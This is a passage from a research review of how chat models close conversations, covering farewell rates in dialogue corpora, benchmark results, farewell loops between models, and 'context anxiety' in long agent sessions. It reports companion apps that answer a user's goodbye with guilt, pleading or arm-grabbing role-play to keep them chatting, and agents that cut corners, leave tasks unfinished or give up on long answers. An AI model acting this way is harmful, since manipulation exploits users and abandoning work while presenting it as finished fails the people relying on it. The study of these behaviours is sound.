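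Some of the differences come from how the data were gathered or counted. The enlarged WildChat averages only 1.61 turns across 3.2 million conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that its later months contain many near-identical requests for tasks such as translation, apparently sent by software, and these probably explain the drop. They also warn that WildChat over-represents expert users. Their own 2024 sample from Microsoft's Bing Copilot averages roughly 2.3 turns across 175,061 conversations. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, report higher averages of 6.9 for ShareChat and 3.3 for WildChat, but they counted only replies that a user answered, which excludes every chat where the user asked once and left.

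No one appears to have published a count of how many conversations in ShareGPT, WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M end in thanks or a farewell, but several partial measures suggest that few do.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. First messages made up 27.07% of the total, so there was about one satisfied message for every 22 conversations. Messages that said only "bye" might have been put in another category, but they are very unlikely to be common enough to make closings frequent.

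After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages refined or corrected an earlier request. The hand-labelled sample in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also contains frequent negative feedback in later turns and little positive feedback anywhere. Many long chats in these logs are evidently long because users have not yet got what they wanted, so they have little reason to say goodbye.

The best counts of farewells come from a different type of chatbot. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched users' messages for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot that people use for idle talk. The share was 11.5% in 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being companion, and 11.8% in 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness.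 People presumably say goodbye more readily to a companion than to a programming assistant, so these shares are probably too high for work chats.

A chatbot with a fixed task can reach a proper close much more often. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data* (2023), chatbots asked people about topics such as the previous day's workout, and 75.7% of the conversations came to a natural end. In about half of the other 91 conversations, participants left without any obvious error by the chatbot. An interview ends once all the questions have been answered, but most work with a general assistant has no such endpoint.

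### Dialogue that models wrote

Developers can also have one model play the user and another the assistant, which is cheaper than recruiting people. Self-Chat contains about 100,000 such dialogues and UltraChat nearly 1.5 million. In the samples compared in *PlatoLM* (Kong, Fan and colleagues, 2023), Self-Chat dialogues average 3.79 turns and UltraChat dialogues average 3.85.

A simulated user can keep asking questions indefinitely, so its developers have to decide when it stops. Self-Chat's developers used an end marker, which the model playing the user writes when it has no more questions. Kong and colleagues, who were training their own simulated user on ShareGPT, decided against a marker. They warned that it would make dialogues stop within one or two rounds, because so many of the real ones did. In their copy of ShareGPT, 81.73% of sessions had between one and ten rounds, and 53.91%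 of those, or 44% of all sessions, had only one or two. They also could not tell whether a user who stopped asking had finished or was pausing between topics. So they let each dialogue run until it passed 2,048 tokens and then started a new one.

Kong and colleagues warned of a kind of imitation, in which a model that learns where dialogues stop will stop in the same places. But their warning was about a model in the user's role writing a marker, and the problem they predicted was stopping too early in short conversations. They gave the warning as a reason for their design and did not report how often an assistant says goodbye.

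No count of farewells seems to exist for model-written dialogue either. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), in *Small Talk, Big Impact*, used 10,000 conversations derived from UltraChat that all end with a user's "thank you". They built the set that way to measure how much energy a polite reply uses, so it can't show how often such endings otherwise occur.

| Corpus | Kind of dialogue | Dialogues | Average length | Thanks or farewells |
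|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, labelled part | Recorded calls | 1,155 | 177 utterances | About two closings per call. No count of calls that end with one. |
| DailyDialog | Written by people | 13,118 | 7.9 speaker turns | No count |
| MultiWOZ | Written by people | 10,438 | 8.9 or 15.4 speaker turns | Unknown |
| ShareGPT | Chatbot logs | 94,145 | 3.5 turns | No count |
| WildChat, first version | Chatbot logs | 1,039,785 | 2.5 turns | No count of endings. Praise or satisfaction in 1.25% of user messages. |
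| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Chatbot logs | 1,000,000 | 2.0 turns | No count |
| ShareChat | Chatbot logs | 142,808 | 4.6 turns | No count |
| Self-Chat | Written by models | About 100,000 | 3.8 turns | No count |
| UltraChat | Written by models | About 1.5 million | 3.8 turns | No count |

### The ending rate

It is tempting to argue that a model trained on short dialogues must find a long one strange and try to finish it. Average length cannot support that argument. What matters is how likely a dialogue is to end once it has already reached a given turn. This is the *ending rate*, which statisticians call the hazard:

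*h*(*n*) = dialogues that end at turn *n* ÷ dialogues that reach turn *n*

The table below shows the formula applied to three invented corpora of 1,000 dialogues each. Each cell gives the number of dialogues that end at that turn, out of those that reached it.

| Turn *n* | Constant ending rate | Rising ending rate | Falling ending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
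| 2 | 160 of 800 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| 3 | 128 of 640 (20%) | 216 of 720 (30%) | 56 of 280 (20%) |
| 4 | 102 of 512 (20%) | 202 of 504 (40%) | 34 of 224 (15%) |
| 5 | 82 of 410 (20%) | 151 of 302 (50%) | 19 of 190 (10%) |

In the first corpus, 200 dialogues end at turn 1 and only 82 at turn 5, but the rate of ending is the same at both turns. Only 410 dialogues reach turn 5, and a fifth of them end there, just as a fifth of all the dialogues end at turn 1. A model can learn what happens at turn 5 only from those 410 dialogues. Although long dialogues are rare in this corpus, it therefore doesn't teach a model that endings become more likely as a conversation goes on.

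If the assistant says goodbye in one ending out of ten, whatever the turn, a perfect imitator of the first corpus would write a closing in 2% of its replies at every turn. With the second corpus, the rate would rise from 1% at turn 1 to 5% at turn 5, and with the third it would fall from 6% to 1%. So imitation predicts more wrap-up moves in long conversations only if *h*(*n*) rises with *n* or if late endings contain a farewell more often than early ones do.

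Rough estimates from published figures show that the ending rate in real chatbot logs falls as conversations go on. In WildChat, 59% of conversations end at turn 1. About a tenth of the rest get past turn 10, which implies an average ending rate of roughly 23% per turn over turns 2 to 10. In Kong and colleagues' copy of ShareGPT, the average is 25% per round over the first two rounds and 13% over the next eight, assuming that all the remaining sessions ran past ten rounds.

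One would expect a falling rate from a mixture of users. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg leaves after one reply, while someone rewriting a thesis stays for thirty. By turn 10, the people with quick questions have left, and those who remain tend to have longer conversations.

MultiWOZ shows the opposite pattern. Around 70% of its dialogues have more than ten speaker turns. If dialogues were equally likely to end at every turn, only about 51% would get that far, even using the higher of its two average lengths. Its dialogues must therefore end rarely at first and more often later. This makes sense because the writers had to complete a task before they could finish, and had little reason to continue afterwards.

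De Freitas and colleagues found that longer conversations with companion chatbots were more likely to contain a farewell, with shares above 50% among the longest. This finding is compatible with an ending rate that rises, stays level or even falls slowly, because they searched the whole of each conversation and a long one has more messages in which a farewell can appear. If every user message had a 1% chance of containing a farewell, about 10% of conversations with ten user messages would have one, as would about 63% of those with a hundred.

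Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, tracked expressions of thanks turn by turn in the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, after removing conversations that looked automated. "Thank you" was typically the user's last message. It became more frequent up to the fourth turn, with no significant increase after that. A model that copied this pattern would be slightly more likely to close at turn 4 than at turn 1, but no more likely at turn 10 than at turn 4. Schneider and colleagues did not look beyond the tenth turn, so their results don't cover sessions that last all evening.

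All of this treats the turn number as the model's only cue. But a model reads the whole conversation, and a remark such as "that was the last bug" is a much better sign of an ending than the number of messages before it. Long conversations may contain more such remarks, so a model could produce more closings in them even if the closing rate falls with turn number in its training data.

### Cut dialogues and silent endings

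Dialogues in a corpus often stop before the original conversation ended, partly because training software limits the length of each text. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on WildChat, they split conversations longer than 2,048 tokens into pieces. Kong and colleagues used the same limit for their simulated user and made each piece end on the assistant's answer. A turn in WildChat averages about 740 tokens, so a piece of that size holds roughly three turns.

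Suppose an eighteen-turn conversation ends with "good night", and the software cuts it into three pieces of six turns each. The first two pieces end mid-task, without a farewell. The third is treated as a new dialogue, so its "good night" comes at turn 6 instead of turn 18. Training on these pieces would expose a model to farewells after a few turns but never at turn 18.

Cutting may also explain why the counts for ShareGPT conflict. Kong and colleagues' figures imply that 18% of sessions have more than ten rounds, which would make the average at least 3.58 rounds per session, but Zhao and colleagues give 3.51. The two groups probably used different versions of the data, and splitting long sessions would lower the average. Both used length limits typical of 2023. A window of 200,000 tokens is nearly a hundred times longer, so a developer training with one has to cut far fewer dialogues.

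The other reason is that users often leave without saying so. LMSYS-Chat-1M stores only complete exchanges. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports 1,498,473 user messages in its English part and exactly as many assistant messages. Every conversation therefore ends with a reply from the assistant. The user may have been satisfied, lost patience or left for an unrelated reason. In a corpus of shared chats, the user may have continued the conversation after creating the link.

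An assistant learns very little about closing from these silent endings. Kong and colleagues trained their assistant only on the assistant's side of each dialogue, following the developers of Vicuna, an early open chat model, so the model reads the user's messages but does not learn to write them. The last reply in a log usually answers the question and finishes with the same end-of-turn token as the other replies, and nothing in it shows that the user never came back. A dialogue that ends this way adds to the ending rate without giving the model any closing words to copy. Even when a user writes "thanks, bye", the assistant mainly learns how to answer a goodbye.

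### Which corpus could teach the habit?

An assistant can learn wrap-up moves from dialogue only if the helper in the training text says the closing words, preferably before the other person has signalled an end. Chatbot logs are a weak source because their ending rate falls, their users seldom express satisfaction, and most users leave without saying so. An assistant could still learn the habit from these logs if the chatbots in them already had it, but nobody seems to have counted how often those chatbots make closing remarks.

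Support dialogues that people wrote to order fit much better. They are designed so that the helper closes the conversation, and if MultiWOZ is typical, endings become more likely as the task proceeds. In the flowchart corpus, however, the farewell comes just after the customer has accepted the solution and thanked the agent. A model that learned this pattern accurately would wait for the thanks. It would try to wrap up before the thanks only if it generalised badly, for instance by treating any solved problem as the end of the call.

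Recorded conversations contain plenty of closings, but the speakers are equals, and their closings follow pre-closings, which a chat model's wrap-up move leaves out. What model-written dialogue teaches depends on the model that wrote it. If that model tends to say "good luck with your project!" in its fourth reply, every assistant trained on its output will learn from examples of an assistant saying it at that point. Of the four kinds of dialogue, this one could most easily spread a small habit from one model to the next. Its closings would be easy to count because UltraChat, a dataset of model-written dialogue, is public.

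Models can also learn closings from text that is not conversation, which is probably where Gemini's "Thank you for watching" came from. Someone making a video or writing a newsletter can sign off without waiting for anyone, because there is no other party who might want to continue. Pretraining data may contain many of these sign-offs, and a count of closings in dialogue corpora would not include them.

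## What do models do when a conversation really is ending?

A model could learn the words people use to close a conversation without learning how closings work. Conversations that have reached a natural end are a good test of this, because people mostly agree on what should happen next. For example, a model shouldn't repeat an explanation after someone says "got it", or try to keep someone talking after they say goodbye. Most of the researchers who have tested models at such points since 2025 were studying something else, such as how to build simulated users. They most often reported the mistake of continuing the conversation.

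### Replying to "got it"

*NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) is a test based on conversation analysis. Each item is a short transcript with the assistant's last line missing, and the model under test writes that line. A second model labels the kind of action the line performs, such as answering, apologising or acknowledging, and a fixed rule determines whether that kind of action belongs there. Whether the reply is factually correct does not affect the score.

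Two of the fourteen patterns in the test concern endings. In a *sequence closer*, the user has received an answer and says something like "got it", "thanks" or "too bad". In a *sequence abort*, the user drops the matter with "never mind" or "forget it". In one transcript, a user asks what Wittgenstein meant by family resemblance, gets a one-sentence explanation and says "Got it." The reply "Glad to help clarify!" passes, but explaining family resemblance again fails, even if the explanation is accurate.

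Moore and colleagues tested six small open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model completed 60 transcripts of each kind: 20 everyday conversations, 20 conversations with a reference text to draw on, and 20 business role-plays. The table shows averages across these three sets. The numbers in the open models' names give their size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

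| Model | Closers passed | Aborts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 2B | 73% | 97% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 78% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 87% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 98% |
| All seven | 75% | 84% |

When models failed, the judge labelled the reply "Answer", meaning the model went on explaining, in 81% of cases for closers and 57% for aborts. In about one in five of all closer transcripts, the model kept talking about something the user had finished with. Moore and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness has made the Llama models less likely to give a bare acknowledgement, but they did not test this.

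Instructions may matter too. The two Qwen models passed 95% or more of the closers in the first two sets but only 60% in the business role-plays, where the model plays someone like a used-car salesman and is told to find out what the customer wants and recommend something. Those instructions might well lead it to keep selling after the customer says "all right".

The labels seem sound. One person independently labelled 60 of the replies and agreed with the judge about passing or failing on 95% of them. A bigger limitation is that the test covers only one of the two possible mistakes, and doesn't check whether a model tries to end the conversation too early. A user who says "Got it" has closed a topic but may have another one ready. The scoring rule accepts several replies to this, including silence, a new topic and a pre-closing. Moore and colleagues define pre-closings more broadly than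 Schegloff and Sacks did, and include announcing that one has to go or referring to a future conversation. A model that answered "Got it" with "Let's pick this up tomorrow" would apparently pass. Claude Haiku 4.5 could therefore score 93% and still tell users to go to bed, as larger Claude models did.

### Putting an assistant in the user's place

In an ordinary chat, the user decides when to stop. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) gave that decision to models acting as users. They wanted these simulated users to behave like real ones, including by leaving, so that developers could test assistants in realistic conversations.

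The researchers built UserLM-8b from the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had not been trained as an assistant. They trained it on the user's side of 343,951 WildChat conversations and added a special token for it to produce where the real user had stopped writing. For comparison, they told ordinary assistants, including GPT-4o, to play the user and produce the same token once the user's goal was met. They then tested all the models on 8,011 conversations from PRISM, which UserLM-8b had not trained on, and compared the endings each model predicted with the real ones.

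The score, called F1, combines precision and recall. Precision, *P*, is the share of predicted endings that were real. Recall, *R*, is the share of real endings that the model predicted.

*F*1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

F1 here runs from 0 to 100. UserLM-8b scored 63.5, and a version with one billion parameters scored 56.8. The assistants scored far lower, with 15.3 for GPT-4o mini, 3.5 for the assistant version of Llama 3 8B and 1.4 for GPT-4o. A model that never wrongly predicted an ending would score 1.4 if it caught about seven endings in a thousand.

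The comparison is somewhat unfair because the assistants were told to stop when the user had got what they wanted, whereas real users also leave because they are bored or have to go. UserLM-8b had learned from WildChat how often people leave after one or two replies. But GPT-4o also had a more basic problem with staying in the user's role. In another test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the other side said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, supplied an answer in 61% of these trials. It was still acting as an assistant, which usually responds to whatever comes next.

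Kong and colleagues may have overestimated the risk that an end marker would cut dialogues off too early. When UserLM-8b later talked to GPT-4o about programming and mathematics problems, the conversations typically lasted two to seven turns, although Naous and colleagues had by then added some guardrails to UserLM-8b's output.

### Two assistants and no user

If both sides of a conversation are assistants, there may be nobody to end it. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* when they generated artificial counselling dialogues. They paired GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in various combinations. One model played a person in crisis texting for help, and the other played the counsellor. A program ended the dialogue when it detected a farewell or another sign of winding down. Otherwise the dialogue stopped after 150 turns.

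The pairs frequently missed natural stopping points, even though both models could read the whole conversation and had instructions about its length. Dialogues often ran until they hit the 150-turn limit. Gong and colleagues do not say how often, but the 190 dialogues in their main two-model set average 46 utterances, so most of those must have stopped long before the limit.

The program would have stopped a dialogue at the first farewell it recognised. In a dialogue that reached the limit, neither model had started to close in words the program could detect, which is the opposite of a wrap-up move. The instructions probably contributed. They told the counsellor to ask follow-up questions that move the conversation forward, and told the person in crisis to doubt the counsellor's suggestions. Neither prompt mentioned how to end the conversation. Two human actors with the same instructions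 might also have talked for a long time.

In other set-ups, models sometimes ended conversations too soon. When Gong and colleagues asked a single model to write both sides of a dialogue, some dialogues came out far too long and others ended too early. In their final prompt, they told the model not to conclude before message 60 and reminded it at message 30 that it was only halfway. They also describe SimPsyDial, an earlier set of counselling dialogues between two copies of GPT-4. Its developers told the model playing the client not to thank the counsellor or say goodbye early, presumably because they had seen or expected early goodbyes. SimPsyDial dialogues average 26 utterances.

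Assistants also misjudge endings when they talk to people. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) studies an agent that started conversations with users about their plans for the day. One of the agent's weaknesses was tracking where a conversation stood and deciding when to end it.

### Farewell loops

When two chat models are talking and one says goodbye, they may be unable to stop saying it. People on the telephone can hang up after the second "bye" of a terminal exchange, but chat models can't leave the conversation at that point because of the way software passes messages between them.

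Suppose model A writes "Goodbye!" and model B answers "Goodbye, take care!" That completes the adjacency pair, and a person in A's position would hang up. But the software delivers B's farewell to A as a new message, and A has to write something. The most likely reply is another goodbye, which puts B in the same position. Each reply completes one pair and starts the next. This happens easily with farewells because both halves of the pair use nearly the same words. An answer doesn't usually look like a question, so it is less likely to prompt another answer.

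A model could break the loop by producing only its end-of-turn token, the equivalent of silence. Its training data probably contained very few empty replies, so it is unlikely to do this. Otherwise, the loop continues until the software stops it, unless the model has a tool for leaving the conversation.

Researchers began connecting chat models to one another in 2023. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023) describes one early framework, CAMEL, in which a person gives two copies of GPT-3.5 a task and assigns each a role. One acts as the user and hands out work, and the other acts as the assistant and does it. The person leaves them to reach a solution, so nobody is there to notice when the exchange has finished.

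*MARG* (2024) describes a system in which a leader model and several worker models review scientific papers together. Often when the work was complete, the leader thanked the workers for their cooperation, the workers replied "You're welcome, Agent 0", and the leader thanked them for their responses. The paper calls this a "loop of unending pleasantries". The messages in these loops typically became identical, so the developers had the software detect duplicates and tell the model not to send the same message again. They also reminded the leader, whenever messages arrived, that it had to use a special command to reply. Text without the command went to nobody, so the leader could avoid replying by leaving the command out.

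Newer models still do this. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, an AI Alignment Forum post with runs from February 2026, pairs of models talked for 30 turns after an opening such as "You have complete freedom to discuss whatever you want." An attractor state is a pattern that conversations settle into and stay in. One was a "farewell ceremony that can't stop", in which the last dozen or so turns repeated lines such as "Until then" and "The echo endures". In another, a "performative goodbye" took up 30 to 50% of the conversation, by the post's estimate. In a third, the models drafted rules of governance and kept refining them, and never said goodbye.

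These figures describe selected patterns and do not show how often a pair of models gets stuck. The closest thing to a rate comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of that model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, then continued with exchanges of symbols. Ko and Geiping did not count farewells in their own experiments, which were 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They found that each model drifted towards its own characteristic kind of ending when it talked to a copy of itself, even after the researchers removed the opposing roles. If farewell loops behave in the same way, some models should be much more prone to them than others.

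Noticing the loop does not help the models leave it. An undated blog post, *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, quotes a model announcing that it will "truly stop responding now" and its partner agreeing to stop too. A few lines later, one of them correctly remarks that "we keep saying we'll stop but then responding to each statement about stopping", but it has to send another message to say so.

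This doesn't mean that models don't know how a closing works. A commenter on the forum post wondered what people would do if they had to take turns talking over a radio forever. People might well run out of things to say and start repeating goodbyes too. Some of the looping also has little to do with farewells. Pretrained models with no assistant training tend to repeat a short phrase when two of them talk to each other. A model that mirrors its partner will also return every goodbye it gets. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 2,500 conversations between agents and found that agents often dropped their own role and mirrored their partner, mostly after seven or more turns.

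The later goodbyes in a loop don't count as wrap-up moves either, since each answers a farewell. The first goodbye might count if it came while there was still something to do.

### Offers that keep a conversation open

GPT-4o can get into a loop of offers instead of farewells, where each offer to continue serves as the next request. Another commenter on the post ran two copies with the same set-up. One copy wrote a long plan for consulting parents and teachers about AI in schools, then invited the other to name another sector to explore. The second copy replied "Certainly!", wrote a longer version of the same plan and ended with its own invitation.

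Some of these endings are general, like "Let me know if you need anything else." Others are specific questions, such as "Want me to turn this into a table?" A specific question calls for an answer, so a user who has finished must either decline or ignore it. Ignoring it does no harm, but the offer still makes more work seem like the normal next step, whereas a wrap-up move makes it seem normal to leave.

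Closing offers are a normal part of human conversation, which makes them hard to classify as errors. In the transcripts that Moore and colleagues use to illustrate their patterns, the ideal reply to both "All right" and "Never mind" is "Is there anything else you'd like to know?", which lets the user either leave or continue. Because the benchmark counts this question as correct, you cannot tell from its scores how often a model asks it. Asking once is helpful, but a model that asks after every answer is no longer responding to anything the user has done, and it becomes as tiresome as the crowd workers who kept asking "Anything else?"

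### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

Some chatbots go further and try to keep users talking after they have plainly said goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues, who counted users' farewells, also examined how companion apps reply to them. They collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then the researchers sent a prewritten farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

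In five of the six apps, 37.4% of the replies to a user's goodbye used a tactic to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, the well-being companion Flourish, produced no such replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss or described physically holding the user back. "The number was much, much larger than any of us had anticipated," De Freitas said in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

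The team then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six fixed replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a short exchange of this kind and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

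| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
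| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye did. Promising one more thing worked best, and it made people no more inclined to quit the app than a neutral farewell did. In another experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

People stayed because they treated the companion as someone whose agreement they needed before leaving, as they would on the telephone, and not because they were enjoying themselves. They did this even though they had an "End Conversation" button in front of them. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which someone wrote again after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of the people were polite about it. When a companion pleaded not to be left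 alone, one person wrote "You take care of yourself too". Another, after Jessie had grabbed their arm, suggested talking again after eight in the evening.

The experiment was partly artificial because participants said goodbye when the researchers told them to, not when they wanted to leave. The survey of apps covers only replies after four exchanges, and a companion might behave differently with someone who has used it for two years.

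De Freitas and colleagues think business incentives explain why the apps differ. The five apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they gain when users stay. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers could only observe the apps from outside, so they could not tell whether a company had written instructions to hold on to users, trained its model on what kept people chatting, or done neither. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they talked to popular characters, and users write many of Character.ai's characters. A reply in which a character grabs someone's arm reads like role-play fiction, and a model could have learned it from such fiction. Replika, which offers a single company-designed companion, still had a rate of 31%.

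### Opposite habits from similar text

Human conversation has precedents for all of this. The callers whom Schegloff and Sacks recorded reopened closings as well as starting them, and "before you go, I want to say one more thing" closely resembles their "Oh by the way". A model that has learned from human text can produce phrases that end a conversation or prolong it, but the text alone does not determine which it will use.

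The clearest comparison is between two models built from Llama 3 8B, which therefore share the same pretraining on human text. Meta trained one as an assistant, and Naous and colleagues trained the other to simulate a user. The simulated user was far better at predicting endings, so the difference must have arisen after pretraining. The later training is the probable cause, though the assistant was also relying on a prompt, while the simulated user had been trained on this specific task.

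This counts against the simplest version of the imitation hypothesis, in which models close conversations because people do. It doesn't count against imitation in general, since UserLM-8b learned when to stop by imitating users, who do end conversations. An assistant's example replies come from the other side of the conversation, where there is normally another message to answer, so a model that imitated them should tend to carry on, as most of the assistants in these tests did. If this explanation is right, Claude's bedtime messages are an exception and need a more specific cause than familiarity with human goodbyes. One possible cause is example dialogues in which the helper closes the conversation. Another is a preference for replies that sound caring, which could produce "get some rest" in an assistant and "please don't leave" in a companion.

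## Are wrap-up moves more likely in longer conversations?

Some of the people who complained about Claude's bedtime messages were in long working sessions, so conversation length is a plausible cause. But people in long sessions read more replies, so they would see more wrap-up moves even if length had no effect on the model. Length matters only if the rate per reply rises, so that the eightieth reply is more likely to contain a wrap-up move than the fifth.

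### Five kinds of length

As a conversation gets longer, several things change at once. It has more turns and tokens, and it fills more of the context window. The time of day seems later, because the text now includes a day's work or a mention of dinner. The task also looks closer to finished.

A model might try to wrap up more often as the number of turns grows if it has learned an ending rate that rises with turn count, though real chatbot logs do not seem to contain that pattern. It might also do so when its context window is nearly full, if it treats the limit as a deadline. A late hour or a finished task could have the same effect if the model imitates people, who go to bed at night and tend to close a conversation when a topic ends.

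In an ordinary session all five rise together, but a researcher can vary them separately. A user who pastes in a long contract may reach 50,000 tokens in the first turn. Those tokens fill a quarter of a 200,000-token window but only a twentieth of a one-million-token window. A user can also mention in the first message that it is midnight.

### A model that hurries as its window fills

The best-known example of a link between length and finishing early is Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour near the limit of its context window. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025), an article in Fortune, reports findings from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. As the limit approached, the model began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions. It also cut corners or left tasks unfinished when plenty of room remained. It underestimated how many tokens it had left, and Cognition's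 researchers remarked that it was "very precise about these wrong estimates". They called the behaviour context anxiety, though the name is not evidence that the model feels anything.

Sonnet 4.5 could react to its context window because Anthropic's software gives it a token count. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, the system prompt states the size of the window. After each tool call (a request by the model to run a program or read a file), the software adds the number of tokens used and remaining. Only Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 receive this count. It is unclear why Sonnet 4.5 still misjudged how much space it had left.

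Cognition's workaround was to enable a version of the model with a million-token window and use only 200,000 tokens of it. The model went back to working normally. Sessions could be just as long as before, but 200,000 tokens now filled a fifth of the window instead of all of it. This suggests that the trigger was the share of the window used, rather than the number of turns or tokens. However, Nolan's report includes no counts from Cognition, and the two versions may have differed in other ways.

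Anthropic's engineers ran into the same problem with agents that write software for hours at a time. An article by the company describes models that "begin wrapping up work prematurely" as they approach what they take to be their context limit. One remedy was compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary so the same agent can continue. This wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, so the engineers had to use context resets, which clear the context window and start a fresh agent with a written handover of the work so far and the next steps. Resets worked, but made each run slower and more complicated.

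Compaction did not stop the model from hurrying, even though a compacted conversation takes up much less of the context window. This is hard to explain if the effect depends simply on how full the window is. Perhaps the summary left enough signs of a long session to keep the model hurrying, but this is a guess, because the article gives no rates.

Developers can also tell the model that it doesn't need to stop early because the software will compact the conversation automatically. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests putting this in the system prompt, and warns that Claude might otherwise wrap up its work as it nears the context limit.

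Leaving a task unfinished is not in itself a wrap-up move. A premature summary is closer to one, especially if the agent presents it as the end of the session.

### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, is the first systematic study of context anxiety. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and twelve need 4,095. The models had to write out every move, so the researchers knew how long a correct answer had to be.

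Researchers gave six models 270 puzzles each, with between 2 and 12 disks. A language model judge then searched the models' reasoning for remarks that the full answer would be too long to write out. The researchers called a failure anxiety-driven if the model gave up with such a remark, and capability-driven if it tried and got the moves wrong.

| Model | Anxiety-driven share of failures |
|---|---|
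| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4 Mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that made context anxiety widely known, ranks near the bottom. This fits Cognition's account quite well, because each puzzle started a new conversation, which left nearly the whole context window free, and a model that makes no tool calls receives no countdown.

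For the same model and puzzle size, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained such remarks, and correct answers with them were 54% longer. In a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, accuracy was also lower with such remarks, but correct answers were shorter.

Igbinedion and colleagues think models give up because they overestimate how long the answer will be. They asked each model how many tokens its solution had taken. The estimates were about 24% too high where the reasoning contained such remarks and 19% too low where it did not. But the models made these estimates afterwards, when they could see the solution, so the misjudgement may accompany giving up without causing it.

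Some of the concern was also justified, and declining to list the 4,095 moves of a twelve-disk solution was not obviously a mistake under the experiment's output limits. The paper estimates that Claude models need about 25 tokens per move, so the full solution would take about 102,000 tokens, and their limit was 64,000. That estimate may be too high, since the paper also reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of the twelve-disk puzzles. DeepSeek R1 needed about 53,000 of its 60,000 tokens for the moves alone, which left little room to reason.

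The researchers then showed that training can change the habit. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no remarks about length. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks, and the test puzzles had odd numbers. With seven disks, the rate of such remarks fell from 63% to 34%. With five disks, accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, while a copy trained on all correct solutions, including those with the remarks, dropped to 47%. Each accuracy figure comes from 30 puzzles. The rise amounts to two more solved puzzles and could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the gap between the two trained copies, which solved 25 and 14. The gap suggests that a model can learn to hesitate from examples that contain hesitation, even when every example ends in a correct answer.

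*Lost in Context* varied only the length of the answer a model had to write, not the number of earlier turns, how full the context window already was or what time it seemed to be. Its models also had a reason to decline one very long answer, but declining an answer is different from treating a conversation as finished.

### Asking a model why it hurried

Igbinedion and colleagues could detect context anxiety only where a model expressed it in words, and readers do not always agree on what those words mean. Three people labelled a sample of 50 reasoning traces, and their agreement with one another was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A panel of judge models agreed with the people at 0.42. The panel flagged 21% of the traces in which the human labels showed no context anxiety, and missed 20% of the traces in which they did.

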